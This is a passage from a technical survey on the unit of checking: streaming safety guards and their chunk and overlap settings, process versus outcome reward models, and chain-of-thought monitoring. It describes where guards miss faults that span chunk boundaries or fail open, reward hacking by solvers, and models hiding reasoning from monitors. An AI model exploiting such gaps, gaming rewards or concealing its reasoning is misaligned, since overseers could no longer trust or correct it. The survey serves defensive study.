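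"Within two sentences" is also earlier than it sounds. Because the text is cut at commas, the opening "Sure, here are the steps." counts as two sentences, though it contains no steps. The guard also reads the user's request, and the strict setting behind these results counts "uncertain" as an alarm. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard flagged 83.5% of unsafe responses at the first chunk. Some of those alarms are probably predictions, based on a dangerous request and a response that starts by agreeing to it. The predictions may be good, but the test doesn't separate them from detections of text that is already harmful.

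Early alarms also save the model from writing the rest of an unsafe response:

| Test set | Share of the response written before the alarm | Tokens saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.7% | 64 |
| SafeRLHF | 18.7% | 90 |
| XSTest | 7.2% | 253 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.7% | 451 |
| StreamSafe | 9.0% | 164 |

Most of the variation between sets probably comes from the length of the responses. Only responses that the guard stops save any tokens. If 1 in 100 responses is unsafe and each alarm saves 164 tokens, the service saves fewer than 2 tokens per response on average, while the guard has to read every response. Early stopping is worthwhile mainly because it protects users, since it saves little computation.

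### How much of the gain comes from the sentence

Yu and colleagues' streaming test gave every guard the prefix at the end of each sentence, so even the token-level guard got no credit for an alarm in the middle of a sentence. The comparison therefore shows which guard judges sentence prefixes best, but not whether sentences are a better unit than tokens. Yu and colleagues nevertheless attribute the results to the sentence as a unit, arguing that tokens carry too little meaning and complete responses arrive too late.

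The guards also differ in size, base model and training data. On finished responses they are nearly equal, with average F1 scores of 88.7 for SentGuard, 88.5 for Qwen3Guard-Gen and 88.3 for WildGuard-7B. SentGuard does better on incomplete text, which its extra training covered.

Yu and colleagues tested that training directly by building a second version of SentGuard from complete responses alone. The table shows the share of unsafe responses that each version caught, with WildGuard-7B for comparison:

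| Guard | WildGuardTest, by sentence 1 | By sentence 2 | StreamSafe, by sentence 1 | By sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard, complete responses only | 53.9% | 61.3% | 49.9% | 66.9% |
| SentGuard, with partial responses added | 83.5% | 88.7% | 54.5% | 89.7% |
| WildGuard-7B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 48.5% | 61.5% |

Every row uses the same checking schedule. Without partial responses in its training data, SentGuard caught fewer unsafe responses on WildGuardTest than WildGuard did, so checking at sentence ends gave it no special advantage there. Adding them raised first-sentence detection by 30 points. Much of SentGuard's lead therefore comes from training on partial responses, and a designer could train a token-level guard the same way.

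The size of the base model seems to matter little. Yu and colleagues repeated the training on four base models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and on StreamSafe all four caught 89.5% to 89.8% of unsafe responses by the second sentence.

The comparison of the two versions doesn't include their false alarm rates. Yu and colleagues argue that the improvement is more than a shift in threshold because it persists at later sentences, but a guard that flagged more readily would also catch more at every sentence. The full version's false alarm rate on WildGuardTest is 4.5%, which is low enough that a threshold shift is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, though it could explain part of it.

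To measure the effect of the unit alone, an experimenter would train one guard on prefixes that end at every kind of position, then run it after every token, after every sentence and once at the end. The experimenter would set a threshold for each schedule so that all three produce the same number of false alarms per response. Neither Yu and colleagues nor the Qwen team ran this comparison. When the Qwen team compared token-level and whole-response guards, they changed both the schedule and the classifier's output layer.

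### What rereading costs

Yu and colleagues also object that a token-level guard must be called for every token. But as the earlier 160-token example showed, the amount of text a guard rereads matters more than the number of calls.

If a response has $T$ tokens and a chunk guard rereads everything so far after every $c$ tokens, as in the speed test in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, where $c$ was 32, it processes

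$$c\left(1+2+\dots+\frac{T}{c}\right) = \frac{T(T+c)}{2c}$$

tokens in total. Doubling the length of a long response roughly quadruples the work. For a response of 1,600 tokens, leaving the prompt aside, the totals are:

| Guard | Checks | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, keeping earlier computation | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Every 10 tokens, rereading everything | 160 | 128,800 |
| Every 32 tokens, rereading everything | 50 | 40,800 |
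| Every 200 tokens, rereading everything | 8 | 7,200 |
| Every 200 tokens, rereading only the last 50 | 8 | 1,950 |
| Once, at the end | 1 | 1,600 |

Reusing earlier computation is what reduces the work, and a designer can do that with any unit, including chunks. A chunk guard that does so would process 1,600 tokens plus any it writes as a verdict. It could also read each ten-token chunk in one pass, which graphics processors do faster than ten passes of one token each.

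Rereading isn't always slower in practice. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, timed a much simpler guard that looks for forbidden text patterns. One version stores how far each pattern has matched, and the other searches the whole response again after every chunk. On 16,384 characters in chunks of 64, storing the progress took 30.2 ms and searching again took 96.6 ms. With chunks of 512 characters, searching again was faster, at 12.4 ms against 29.4 ms, because it ran fewer times and used a highly optimised search routine. An operator with large chunks and moderate response lengths may therefore not need anything more complex than a repeated search.

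### Faults that cross a boundary

A guard can avoid most of the rereading by checking only the newest chunk and a little text before it, but it may then miss a fault that spans chunks.

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language models, can check output in chunks. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the default chunk is 200 tokens, and each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. If a fault begins at token 140 and can be recognized only with token 205, neither check covers all of it.

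With chunks of $c$ tokens and an overlap of $w$, some check sees the whole of any fault up to $w+1$ tokens long. For a longer fault of $s$ tokens that starts at a random point well into the response, the chance that one check contains all of it is

$$P = \frac{c+w-s+1}{c}$$

until $s$ exceeds $c+w$, when the chance is zero. NVIDIA suggests two other settings, one for low latency and one for safety, and the three compare as follows:

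| Setting | Chunk and overlap | 30-token fault | 60-token fault | 100-token fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low latency | 50 and 20 | 82% | 22% | 0% |
| Default | 200 and 50 | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Safety first | 300 and 75 | 100% | 100% | 92% |

An invented name or a leaked phone number fits easily within any of these overlaps, though the guard may not receive the earlier sentence that identifies whose number it is. A dangerous procedure that runs over several paragraphs often won't fit. These percentages show how often the guard receives only part of a fault. They don't predict detection rates, because a guard can still recognise many faults from a part.

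No fixed overlap is enough for every pattern. Frost's example is a rule that forbids one phrase followed by another on the same line, with anything in between. However long the overlap is, a writer can put more text than that between the two phrases. Frost's guard keeps a record of partial matches instead of the text itself, so it can connect the phrases at any distance. It also decides before releasing the chunk that completes a match.

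Frost proved that this method always makes the same decision as searching the full text again at every boundary, and found no disagreement in 101,653 test cases. The guarantee covers only the patterns on the operator's list, so a paraphrase gets through. The first part of a forbidden pattern also gets through if it arrives in an earlier chunk than the rest.

Where the system splits the text can also affect whether the guard blocks it. Suppose the blocklist includes the whole word "shape" but "shapes" is permitted. If a chunk ends just before the "s" in "shapes", the guard finds a match and wrongly blocks the text. Splitting at punctuation or spaces mostly avoids this error, which is more likely when the system splits after a set number of characters.

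### Settings in commercial services

Amazon's Bedrock divides text into chunks by character count. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters, which is about 12 tokens of English and close to the average length of SentGuard's chunks. A chunk can end mid-word, as in an example where a three-character interval splits "Agent" in two. By default, Bedrock holds each chunk until the check is done, but an operator can switch to the asynchronous mode described earlier.

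Checking text every 50 characters, the default interval, suits chat better than code. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes a team of 15 developers whose coding assistants each produce functions of about 5,000 characters. Each function needs 100 checks at the default interval, and the service starts rejecting requests when all the developers work at once. Raising the interval to 1,000 characters cuts the checks per function to 5.

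The longer interval also lowers the price, because AWS bills text in units of 1,000 characters and counts a shorter piece as a full unit. With three kinds of safeguard switched on, checking the 5,000-character function uses 300 units at the default interval and 15 at the longer one. However, the longer interval makes the stream jerky. At 40 tokens per second, 1,000 characters take roughly six seconds to generate, and in the default mode the user sees none of them until the check is done.

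Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, also holds and checks text by default. Microsoft's *Content streaming* doesn't give the buffer's size. With the optional asynchronous filter, Azure sends every token immediately, and Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation. That is around 250 tokens, longer than the average response in Yu and colleagues' delay test. A user could therefore finish reading a short harmful answer before the warning arrives. In a sample exchange about song lyrics, the filter's alarm covers characters 65 to 1,056.

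Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. An application that uses the asynchronous filter should be able to remove text it has already displayed. Microsoft's copyright commitment to customers might not cover copyrighted material that the filter flags late. According to an older Microsoft page, *Content filtering*, only approved customers could use the asynchronous filter, but it is now open to all.

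According to the same older page, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, and the response carries an error message that the application has to look for. An operator who chooses buffering for safety should therefore also find out what the service does when the filter fails to run.

NVIDIA's default is the riskiest of the three for users:

| Service | Default amount of text per check | Default order | Alternative |
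|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 50 characters | check, then show | show, then check in the background |
| Azure | buffer of unstated size | check, then show | show, with a warning within about 1,000 characters |
| NeMo Guardrails | 200 tokens, plus 50 of overlap | show, then check | check, then show |

With NeMo's default settings, a user receives all 200 tokens of a chunk before the guardrail checks it. According to the NVIDIA documentation, the buffer fills before the user sees anything, whether the check runs before or after the chunk is sent. At 40 tokens per second that takes five seconds, so the default starts slowly and still shows the user unchecked text. Checking each chunk before sending it adds only the time for one check per chunk, which is a small delay if the check takes tens of milliseconds.

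None of this documentation gives detection or false alarm rates for different chunk sizes. The defaults show what each company considers a reasonable balance of delay and cost, and an operator who changes them has to measure the effect on accuracy.

### When to wait for the whole response

Waiting to check text until it is finished is the simplest choice when nobody uses it sooner. AWS argues for this approach for code, comparing the guardrail to the tests that programmers run before they commit a change to a shared project. The service checks the user's request, lets the model write without interruption, and checks the result before saving it. AWS's reason for not checking drafts and intermediate reasoning is that nothing has used them yet. But if a coding assistant runs a command partway through its work, the service has to check that command before it runs.

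A check that runs after the text is finished can still examine only a small part of it at a time. One of the code samples in the same AWS guide checks a finished file by sending it in pieces of 1,000 characters with no overlap. A 40-character password at a random position in a long file has about a 4% chance of being split between two pieces. Overlapping the pieces by 39 characters would prevent this.

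Waiting for the whole response is also right when a check needs the complete text, such as a check for a missing warning. A chunk guard's last check covers the whole response, but by then the user has received all of it except the final chunk. A service that must never deliver a medical summary without its warnings has to hold the entire summary until it has been checked.

The choice may also depend on which guard is available. Wang and colleagues argue that guards without access to later text block too much sensitive but harmless material and miss more attacks designed to get around safeguards. SentGuard shows that training on prefixes reduces the problem. But a guard trained only on complete responses, such as WildGuard-7B, can wrongly flag many safe ones when it runs at every sentence. Until the operator can retrain or recalibrate such a guard, running it once at the end is less likely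 to block harmless users.

Waiting to check a short answer until it is complete adds little delay. At 80 tokens per second, a 100-token reply takes 1.25 seconds to write, and a single check adds only 36 ms. A 1,600-token reply would leave the user looking at an empty screen for 20 seconds, so a chunk guard trained on unfinished text is usually the better choice for replies of that length.

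## Scoring each reasoning step or only the final answer

A reward model can usually process the finished solution before scoring it, since no user is waiting. Scoring each step as well helps locate mistakes, but step labels are expensive or unreliable. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether these labels are worth obtaining.

### Where the labels come from

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained an outcome reward model and a process reward model. Each was a language model that predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after every step of a solution. For the outcome reward model, every step in a solution had the same label, which depended on whether the final answer was right. For the process reward model, a step's label depended on whether everything up to that point was right.

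In the coat example, where the model arrives at $78 instead of $68, the outcome labels are "incorrect" on all three lines. The process labels are "correct", "incorrect" and "incorrect". But line 1 also begins many solutions that end at $68. Like a guardrail trained on whole-exchange labels, an outcome reward model therefore learns to score line 1 by how often solutions that start this way succeed. *AutoPSV* (2024) proves this for an optimally trained outcome reward model. The score predicts whether the final answer will be correct, whereas a process reward model's score evaluates the steps written so far.

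The AutoPSV method turns such forecasts into step labels. If the forecast falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the model adds line 2, the relative change is −75%. If the drop exceeds a set threshold, AutoPSV labels line 2 as the first error.

People can also label steps directly. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that is false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. They counted the steps before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. They dropped about a fifth of the data because some problems were ambiguous and some annotators often disagreed with the others, which left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

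Labeling steps with model rollouts costs less than paying annotators. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a model finish each solution eight times from each step. Their "hard" rule calls a step correct if any of the eight continuations reaches the right answer, and their "soft" rule uses the fraction that do. The verifier in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) also learns from such fractions and makes a prediction at the last token of each step.

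A language model can also judge the steps, and its instructions then determine what counts as an error. The prompt for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark built on difficult open-ended mathematics, has the judge reject any step that builds on an earlier error. The prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) has the judge check only whether each step follows from the previous one. "The coat costs $78" follows from line 2, so it is right under the second rule but wrong under Hard2Verify's. Accuracy figures from benchmarks with different rules therefore aren't comparable.

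### Turning step scores into one score

To choose among several solutions, a developer needs one number for each. If the step scores are $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the usual choices are

$$S_{\min} = \min_i s_i, \qquad S_{\text{prod}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad S_{\text{last}} = s_n$$

These rules can disagree completely. Here each of them prefers a different four-step solution:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
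|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.98, 0.70, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.70 | **0.66** | 0.98 |
| C | 0.95, 0.30, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.25 | **0.99** |

The minimum ranks A highest because it has no especially weak step. The product treats each score as an independent chance that the step is correct, so four slightly low scores can reduce it more than one lower score. It also penalises length, since four steps at 0.95 give 0.81 but forty give 0.13. The last score ranks C highest despite its bad second step.

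Zhang and colleagues argue that the right rule for combining step scores depends on how the model learned them. If a score is the chance that this step is correct, the minimum or product makes sense. If the model learned from rollouts, a score is the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. On a hard problem, a perfect solution might score 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 because success becomes more likely as less work remains. The product is then about 0.06 and the minimum 0.2, even though every step is correct. The last score, 1.0, already takes the whole solution into account.

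In their tests, the last step's score worked best for models trained on rollouts, while the minimum and product of the step scores worked better for models trained on human or judge labels. But a developer who uses only the last score is treating the process reward model as an outcome reward model.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They trained one 70-billion-parameter solver to imitate human-written solutions. They prompted the other with five worked examples, then trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. For each test problem, they generated 96 solutions with each solver and picked one by majority vote or with a reward model. Annotators then checked the steps in 200 correct-answer solutions from each system.

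| Solver trained on | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The solver trained on final answers got nearly as many problems right as the one trained on reasoning steps, with far less labelling, but its reasoning was worse. Choosing solutions with a reward model improved both answers and reasoning, and the two reward models did about equally well. Their reasoning error rates, 4.4% and 3.5%, differ by about two solutions in 200. Disagreement between annotators made a much larger difference, since the 4.4% falls to 0.6% if both annotators must report an error and rises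 to 8.3% if only one must.

The test also didn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the process reward model started from the outcome reward model's parameters and so had learned from both step and outcome labels.

The outcome reward model learned to check steps even though it was trained without step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels it was trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the final answer. When they retrained the second solver on solutions that this reward model rated highly, instead of all solutions with right answers, the share of right answers with a wrong step in the reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

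Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step labels a year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, and gathered 800,000 human step labels. Their process reward model picked a correct answer from 1,860 solutions per problem for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for the outcome reward model and 70% for majority voting. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller experiment in which one large reward model supplied both kinds of label for the same solutions, and step labels still gave better results.

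### What rollout labels get wrong

The human labels from that project, known as PRM800K, were too expensive for most teams to replicate, so many used rollouts instead. But rollouts can mislabel steps. A correct step on a hard problem may be marked wrong because the model can't finish the solution, and a wrong step may be marked correct because a continuation repairs the error and reaches the right answer.

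Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem from a correct step. There is a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) that all eight rollouts fail and the hard rule labels the correct step wrong. Now suppose a continuation has a 20% chance of recovering from a wrong step. There is an 83% chance ($1-0.8^8$) that at least one of eight recovers and the rule labels the wrong step correct. Running more rollouts under the same rule makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

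Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models on each kind of label. They tested the models on choosing the best of eight solutions and on ProcessBench, where a model has to locate the first wrong step or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best of eight, accuracy | ProcessBench, F1 |
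|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, public Math-Shepherd set | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Zhang and colleagues | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors and used the least data, but it was no better at choosing answers. None of the four beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. A developer who tested only the choice of answers would have preferred the model in the second row and not noticed that it was weak at finding errors.

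Zhang and colleagues' rollouts and the judge labelled the same 860,000 solutions, so the 6.4-point difference comes from the labels. The human labels cover other solutions, so the 10-point difference between people and the judge may partly reflect which solutions were labelled. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the rollout-trained model accepted only 54% of the fully correct solutions, while the judge-trained model accepted 95%. One would expect this gap if rollouts often mislabel correct steps on hard problems.

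They then kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the error, which left about 40% of them. A model trained on this smaller set located errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on the full set of judge labels. Before filtering, the hard and soft labelling rules performed about equally, but afterwards the hard rule was much better.

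Their final models, trained on a larger filtered set, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that they prompted to act as a judge, scored 87.9, so by early 2025 a strong enough judge could already find errors better than a specially trained reward model.

The 72-billion-parameter model also allows a comparison with an outcome reward model of the same size from the same Qwen family:

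| 72-billion-parameter model | Best of eight, accuracy | ProcessBench, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| Process reward model | 69.3% | 78.3 |

The two reward models were almost equally good at choosing answers, with the outcome reward model ahead on four of the seven test sets, but the process reward model was twice as good at locating errors. The outcome reward model, run on each partial solution in turn, still located errors better than several smaller models presented as process reward models. The outcome and process reward models differ in training data as well as in labels, but these results suggest that step labels add little for a developer who only has to pick an answer.

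### Right answers, wrong steps and repairs

In one problem from Uesato and colleagues' tests, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the solver has to find how many masks he uses in two days. The solver correctly found 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the right answer, 12. Under an outcome label, every line of this solution counts as correct, including the absurd one, and training on final answers reinforces that line too.

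Zhang and colleagues had people check the steps behind right answers and found that solutions with a wrong step were more common on harder problems. ProcessBench has 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The 72-billion-parameter process reward model found the wrong step in 342 (66%). A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human labels found it in 174 (33%), and the same base model trained on the Math-Shepherd rollout labels found it in 19 (4%). Rollout labels are especially poor for these solutions because they depend entirely on final answers.

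Some process reward models also shift towards judging outcomes. Zhang and colleagues tested four public models and found that the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so the step with the final answer often decided the ranking under the minimum rule. The researchers attribute this to the practice of tuning these models only for how well they choose answers.

A model can also make a mistake and then correct it, which causes the opposite problem. Suppose the coat solution had gone like this:

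1. The discount is 15% of 80. That is 12.
2. Take it off the price. 80 − 12 = 78.
3. That can't be right. 80 − 12 = 68.
4. The coat costs $68.

| Line | First-mistake rule | Rollouts, if any repairs line 2 | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | incorrect | correct | correct |
| 3 | incorrect | correct | correct |
| 4 | incorrect | correct | correct |

A trainer would want the error marked wrong and the repair marked right, but the first-mistake rule marks both wrong and the other labels mark both right. Hard2Verify's instructions, read literally, would also mark line 3 wrong, because a correct step has to be consistent with all previous steps and line 3 contradicts line 2. A process reward model trained on first-mistake labels could therefore discourage a solver from correcting itself. The reasoning models described earlier often recover from errors,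 so this matters more for them than for the solvers of 2022.

A judge can avoid the problem by giving separate verdicts on the steps and the solution. In *STRIDE* (2026), a verifier writes an analysis and a verdict for every step, then another verdict for the solution. It can mark line 2 incorrect but lines 3 and 4 and the solution correct. A developer can then discard the solution if every line must be sound, as in a worked example for students, or keep it if only the price matters.

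### When outcome labels are enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain assumptions, learning from one label per solution instead of a label on every step takes less extra data than one might expect.

They treat a solution $\tau$ as a series of $H$ steps, each with its own hidden reward, and let the learner see only the total $R$. The learner looks for a step reward function whose sums match the totals:

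$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

Here $a_h$ is the step and $s_h$ is the situation in which the model takes it. This is possible because solutions share steps. Suppose the first step can be A or A′ and the second B or B′. If A then B earns a total of 1, and A then B′ and A′ then B each earn 0.5, then replacing A with A′ or B with B′ lowers the total by 0.5. The learner can predict that A′ then B′ earns 0, even though no solution in the data contains both.

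The theorem limits how far the learned rewards can misjudge a solver $\pi$. If $J(\pi)$ is its true average total reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the estimate, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out a constant factor,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

$N$ is the number of solutions, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, which must include the true one. $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes a step in a given situation and how often that step appears there in the training data. Older analyses of outcome labels used the ratio for whole solutions instead, which can be exponentially larger.

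Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are statistically no harder to learn from than step labels, "up to polynomial factors in horizon" (powers of $H$). Those factors can still be large. Under their bound, keeping the same guarantee with twice as many steps takes eight times as large an $N$, though the true requirement may be lower because the bound is an upper limit.

The coverage assumption is also harder to satisfy for language models than it sounds. If the situation at each step includes everything the model has written, the last step's situation and action together are the entire solution. $C$ then has to cover whole solutions after all, and may be enormous. Step labels have the same problem, so the comparison still holds, but neither kind of label gets a strong guarantee.

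The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learned step rewards will locate mistakes. In a three-step solution, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 have the same total as three rewards of one third. Both sets predict the outcome perfectly, but they differ at every step. This fits the 72-billion-parameter comparison, in which the outcome reward model was good at choosing answers but bad at locating errors.

A second result concerns rewards that a developer derives from rollouts. One option is to reward each step with the chance of success after it, known as the Q-value. Another is the advantage, which is how much the step changed that chance. For a coat solution that starts with a 0.5 chance of success:

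| Line | Chance of success afterwards (Q-value) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.1 |

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any solver make an optimal process reward, while Q-values can lead to worse results. The advantages add up to the final result minus the chance of success at the start, so a solver can't raise its total by taking a detour. With Q-values, five empty steps inserted where the chance is 0.9 would add 4.5 to the total without improving the solution. The advantage also identifies line 2 as the step with the mistake. A developer has to estimate both quantities from a limited number of rollouts, so the noise described above remains.

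### The return of whole-solution scoring

By the time that theory appeared, DeepSeek had already trained its R1 reasoning model mainly on whether final answers were right. The company's 2025 report on R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, using a trained reward model encourages reward hacking, in which the solver learns to raise its score without solving the problem better, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model.

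The first two complaints are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' findings about labels. The third applies to any learned reward model, including an outcome reward model. R1's training avoided this problem on mathematics by checking answers with fixed rules, which works only where such rules exist. DeepSeek still found step scores useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

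Outcome reward models have also performed well outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares outcome and process reward models across 14 domains. The two kinds did about equally well when they output only a score. When they wrote out an assessment first, outcome models did better and were the most reliable overall. The paper attributes the process models' weaker results to noise in automatic step labels and to the difficulty of scoring long solutions step by step when the solver corrects itself.

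Most evidence on step checking still comes from mathematics. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists several benchmarks for locating errors in mathematical solutions and one, MR-Ben, that spans seven domains including medicine and code.

One of the strongest whole-solution verifiers of 2026 needs no special training. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, show a language model two complete attempts at a task and ask for a score from 1 to 20 for each. An ordinary judge reports only the likeliest score, which produced ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out on a computer's command line. Kwok and colleagues instead average over the probabilities that the model gives to every score:

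$$\bar{s}(\tau) = \sum_{s=1}^{20} s \cdot P(s \mid \text{task}, \tau, \text{criterion})$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gives attempt $\tau$ the score $s$ on one criterion, such as correctness of the output. The final score is the average of $\bar{s}$ over several criteria and repeated assessments. Suppose the judge gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40% chance of a 16, and another a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40% chance of a 10. An ordinary judge reports 15 for both, while the probability-weighted averages are 15.4 and 13.

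Using the probabilities of 20 possible scores instead of one raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Combining three criteria reached 78.3%, compared with 75% to 76% for any one of them. Choosing among agents' attempts this way solved 86.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks. A perfect chooser with access to every attempt on the benchmark's leaderboard would have solved 98.9%, so judging still limits performance even when some agent has already found a solution.

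These gains come from a better way of reading the judge's scores. Kwok and colleagues kept the unit fixed while measuring them, so they aren't evidence that whole attempts are a better unit than steps. The verifier also evaluates the process. In one example, two agents both made a slow database query faster. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results, while the other never checked its query against the original database, which the judge detected. A single score for the whole attempt can therefore reflect a bad step, although a developer would have to read the judge's explanation to find it.

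Kwok and colleagues used their verifier to give more frequent rewards during training. Compared with a single reward at the end, this made learning only about 1.1 times as efficient for an 8-billion-parameter model in mathematics, but about 1.8 times as efficient for robots.

### Where step checking still matters

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback where the result can be checked reliably and completely, and step feedback elsewhere. They expect outcome labels to look better in mathematics than in other domains, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant trained on user satisfaction might learn to steer users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rate each action when it happens, the assistant gets no reward from its later influence on them. But the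 raters have to understand the actions, which is a serious limitation in fields like chip design, where judging each design decision takes much more expertise than measuring the finished product.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case for checking each step. The problem usually states the conclusion in advance, so there is no final answer to compare. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) splits a proof into the smallest possible deductions and has a language model mark each one as verified, open or flawed. The model leaves a step open if it can't confirm it, and marks a step as flawed only if it can point to a specific error. It may not fix a step by supplying a different argument. Otherwise, a capable model could prove the claim in its own way and approve a proof that doesn't work.

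Judges vary a lot in strictness, and an average score can hide this. On one set of olympiad problems in Zhang and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B-Preview located 61% of the errors but accepted only 55% of the correct solutions, so it would throw away nearly half of the good ones. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 97% of the correct solutions but located only 20% of the errors, so it would let most bad solutions through. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) proposes changing a judge's strictness by adjusting its internal activations. It also separates missing an error from placing it at the wrong step. Misplacing an error does no harm in a filter, because the solution is rejected either way, but it would lead a corrector to rewrite the wrong step.

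### Steps that the model doesn't write down

A reward model can score only the steps that appear in the text. If a model writes only "The coat costs $68", the solution has one step, and process and outcome labels are the same. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that the written steps needn't match the model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in its activations. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended monitoring written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that this might not remain possible.

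It is now shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the abstract of the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

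One of their tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Most of the school problems used in the early comparisons are presumably well within that range, so a current model could solve them without visible steps.

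Models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though those tested still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The study doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. But the finding means that a solution whose written steps are all correct may omit the step an overseer most needed to see.

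Both trends seem likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) and some changes to a model's architecture improve reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

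The designer's reason for checking the steps determines how much it matters whether the model actually used them to reach its answer. It doesn't matter when the steps are the product, as in a proof or a worked solution for a student. The designer can require the model to write them out and reject any gaps. But if the designer wants to know how the model reached its answer, such as whether it took a forbidden shortcut, correct written steps are much weaker evidence.

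## Placing rewards on tokens, segments or whole responses

One answer can be less helpful, clear or polite than another without containing an identifiable fault. People judge these qualities most easily by comparing two finished answers. A developer can use their judgements to steer a model while it writes, without changing its weights, or to train it to write better answers. Either way, the developer has to decide which stretch of text to reward.

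### Why a score for whole answers can misjudge half of one

A typical preference reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. Training reduces the Bradley-Terry loss, which is low when the preferred answer scores higher:

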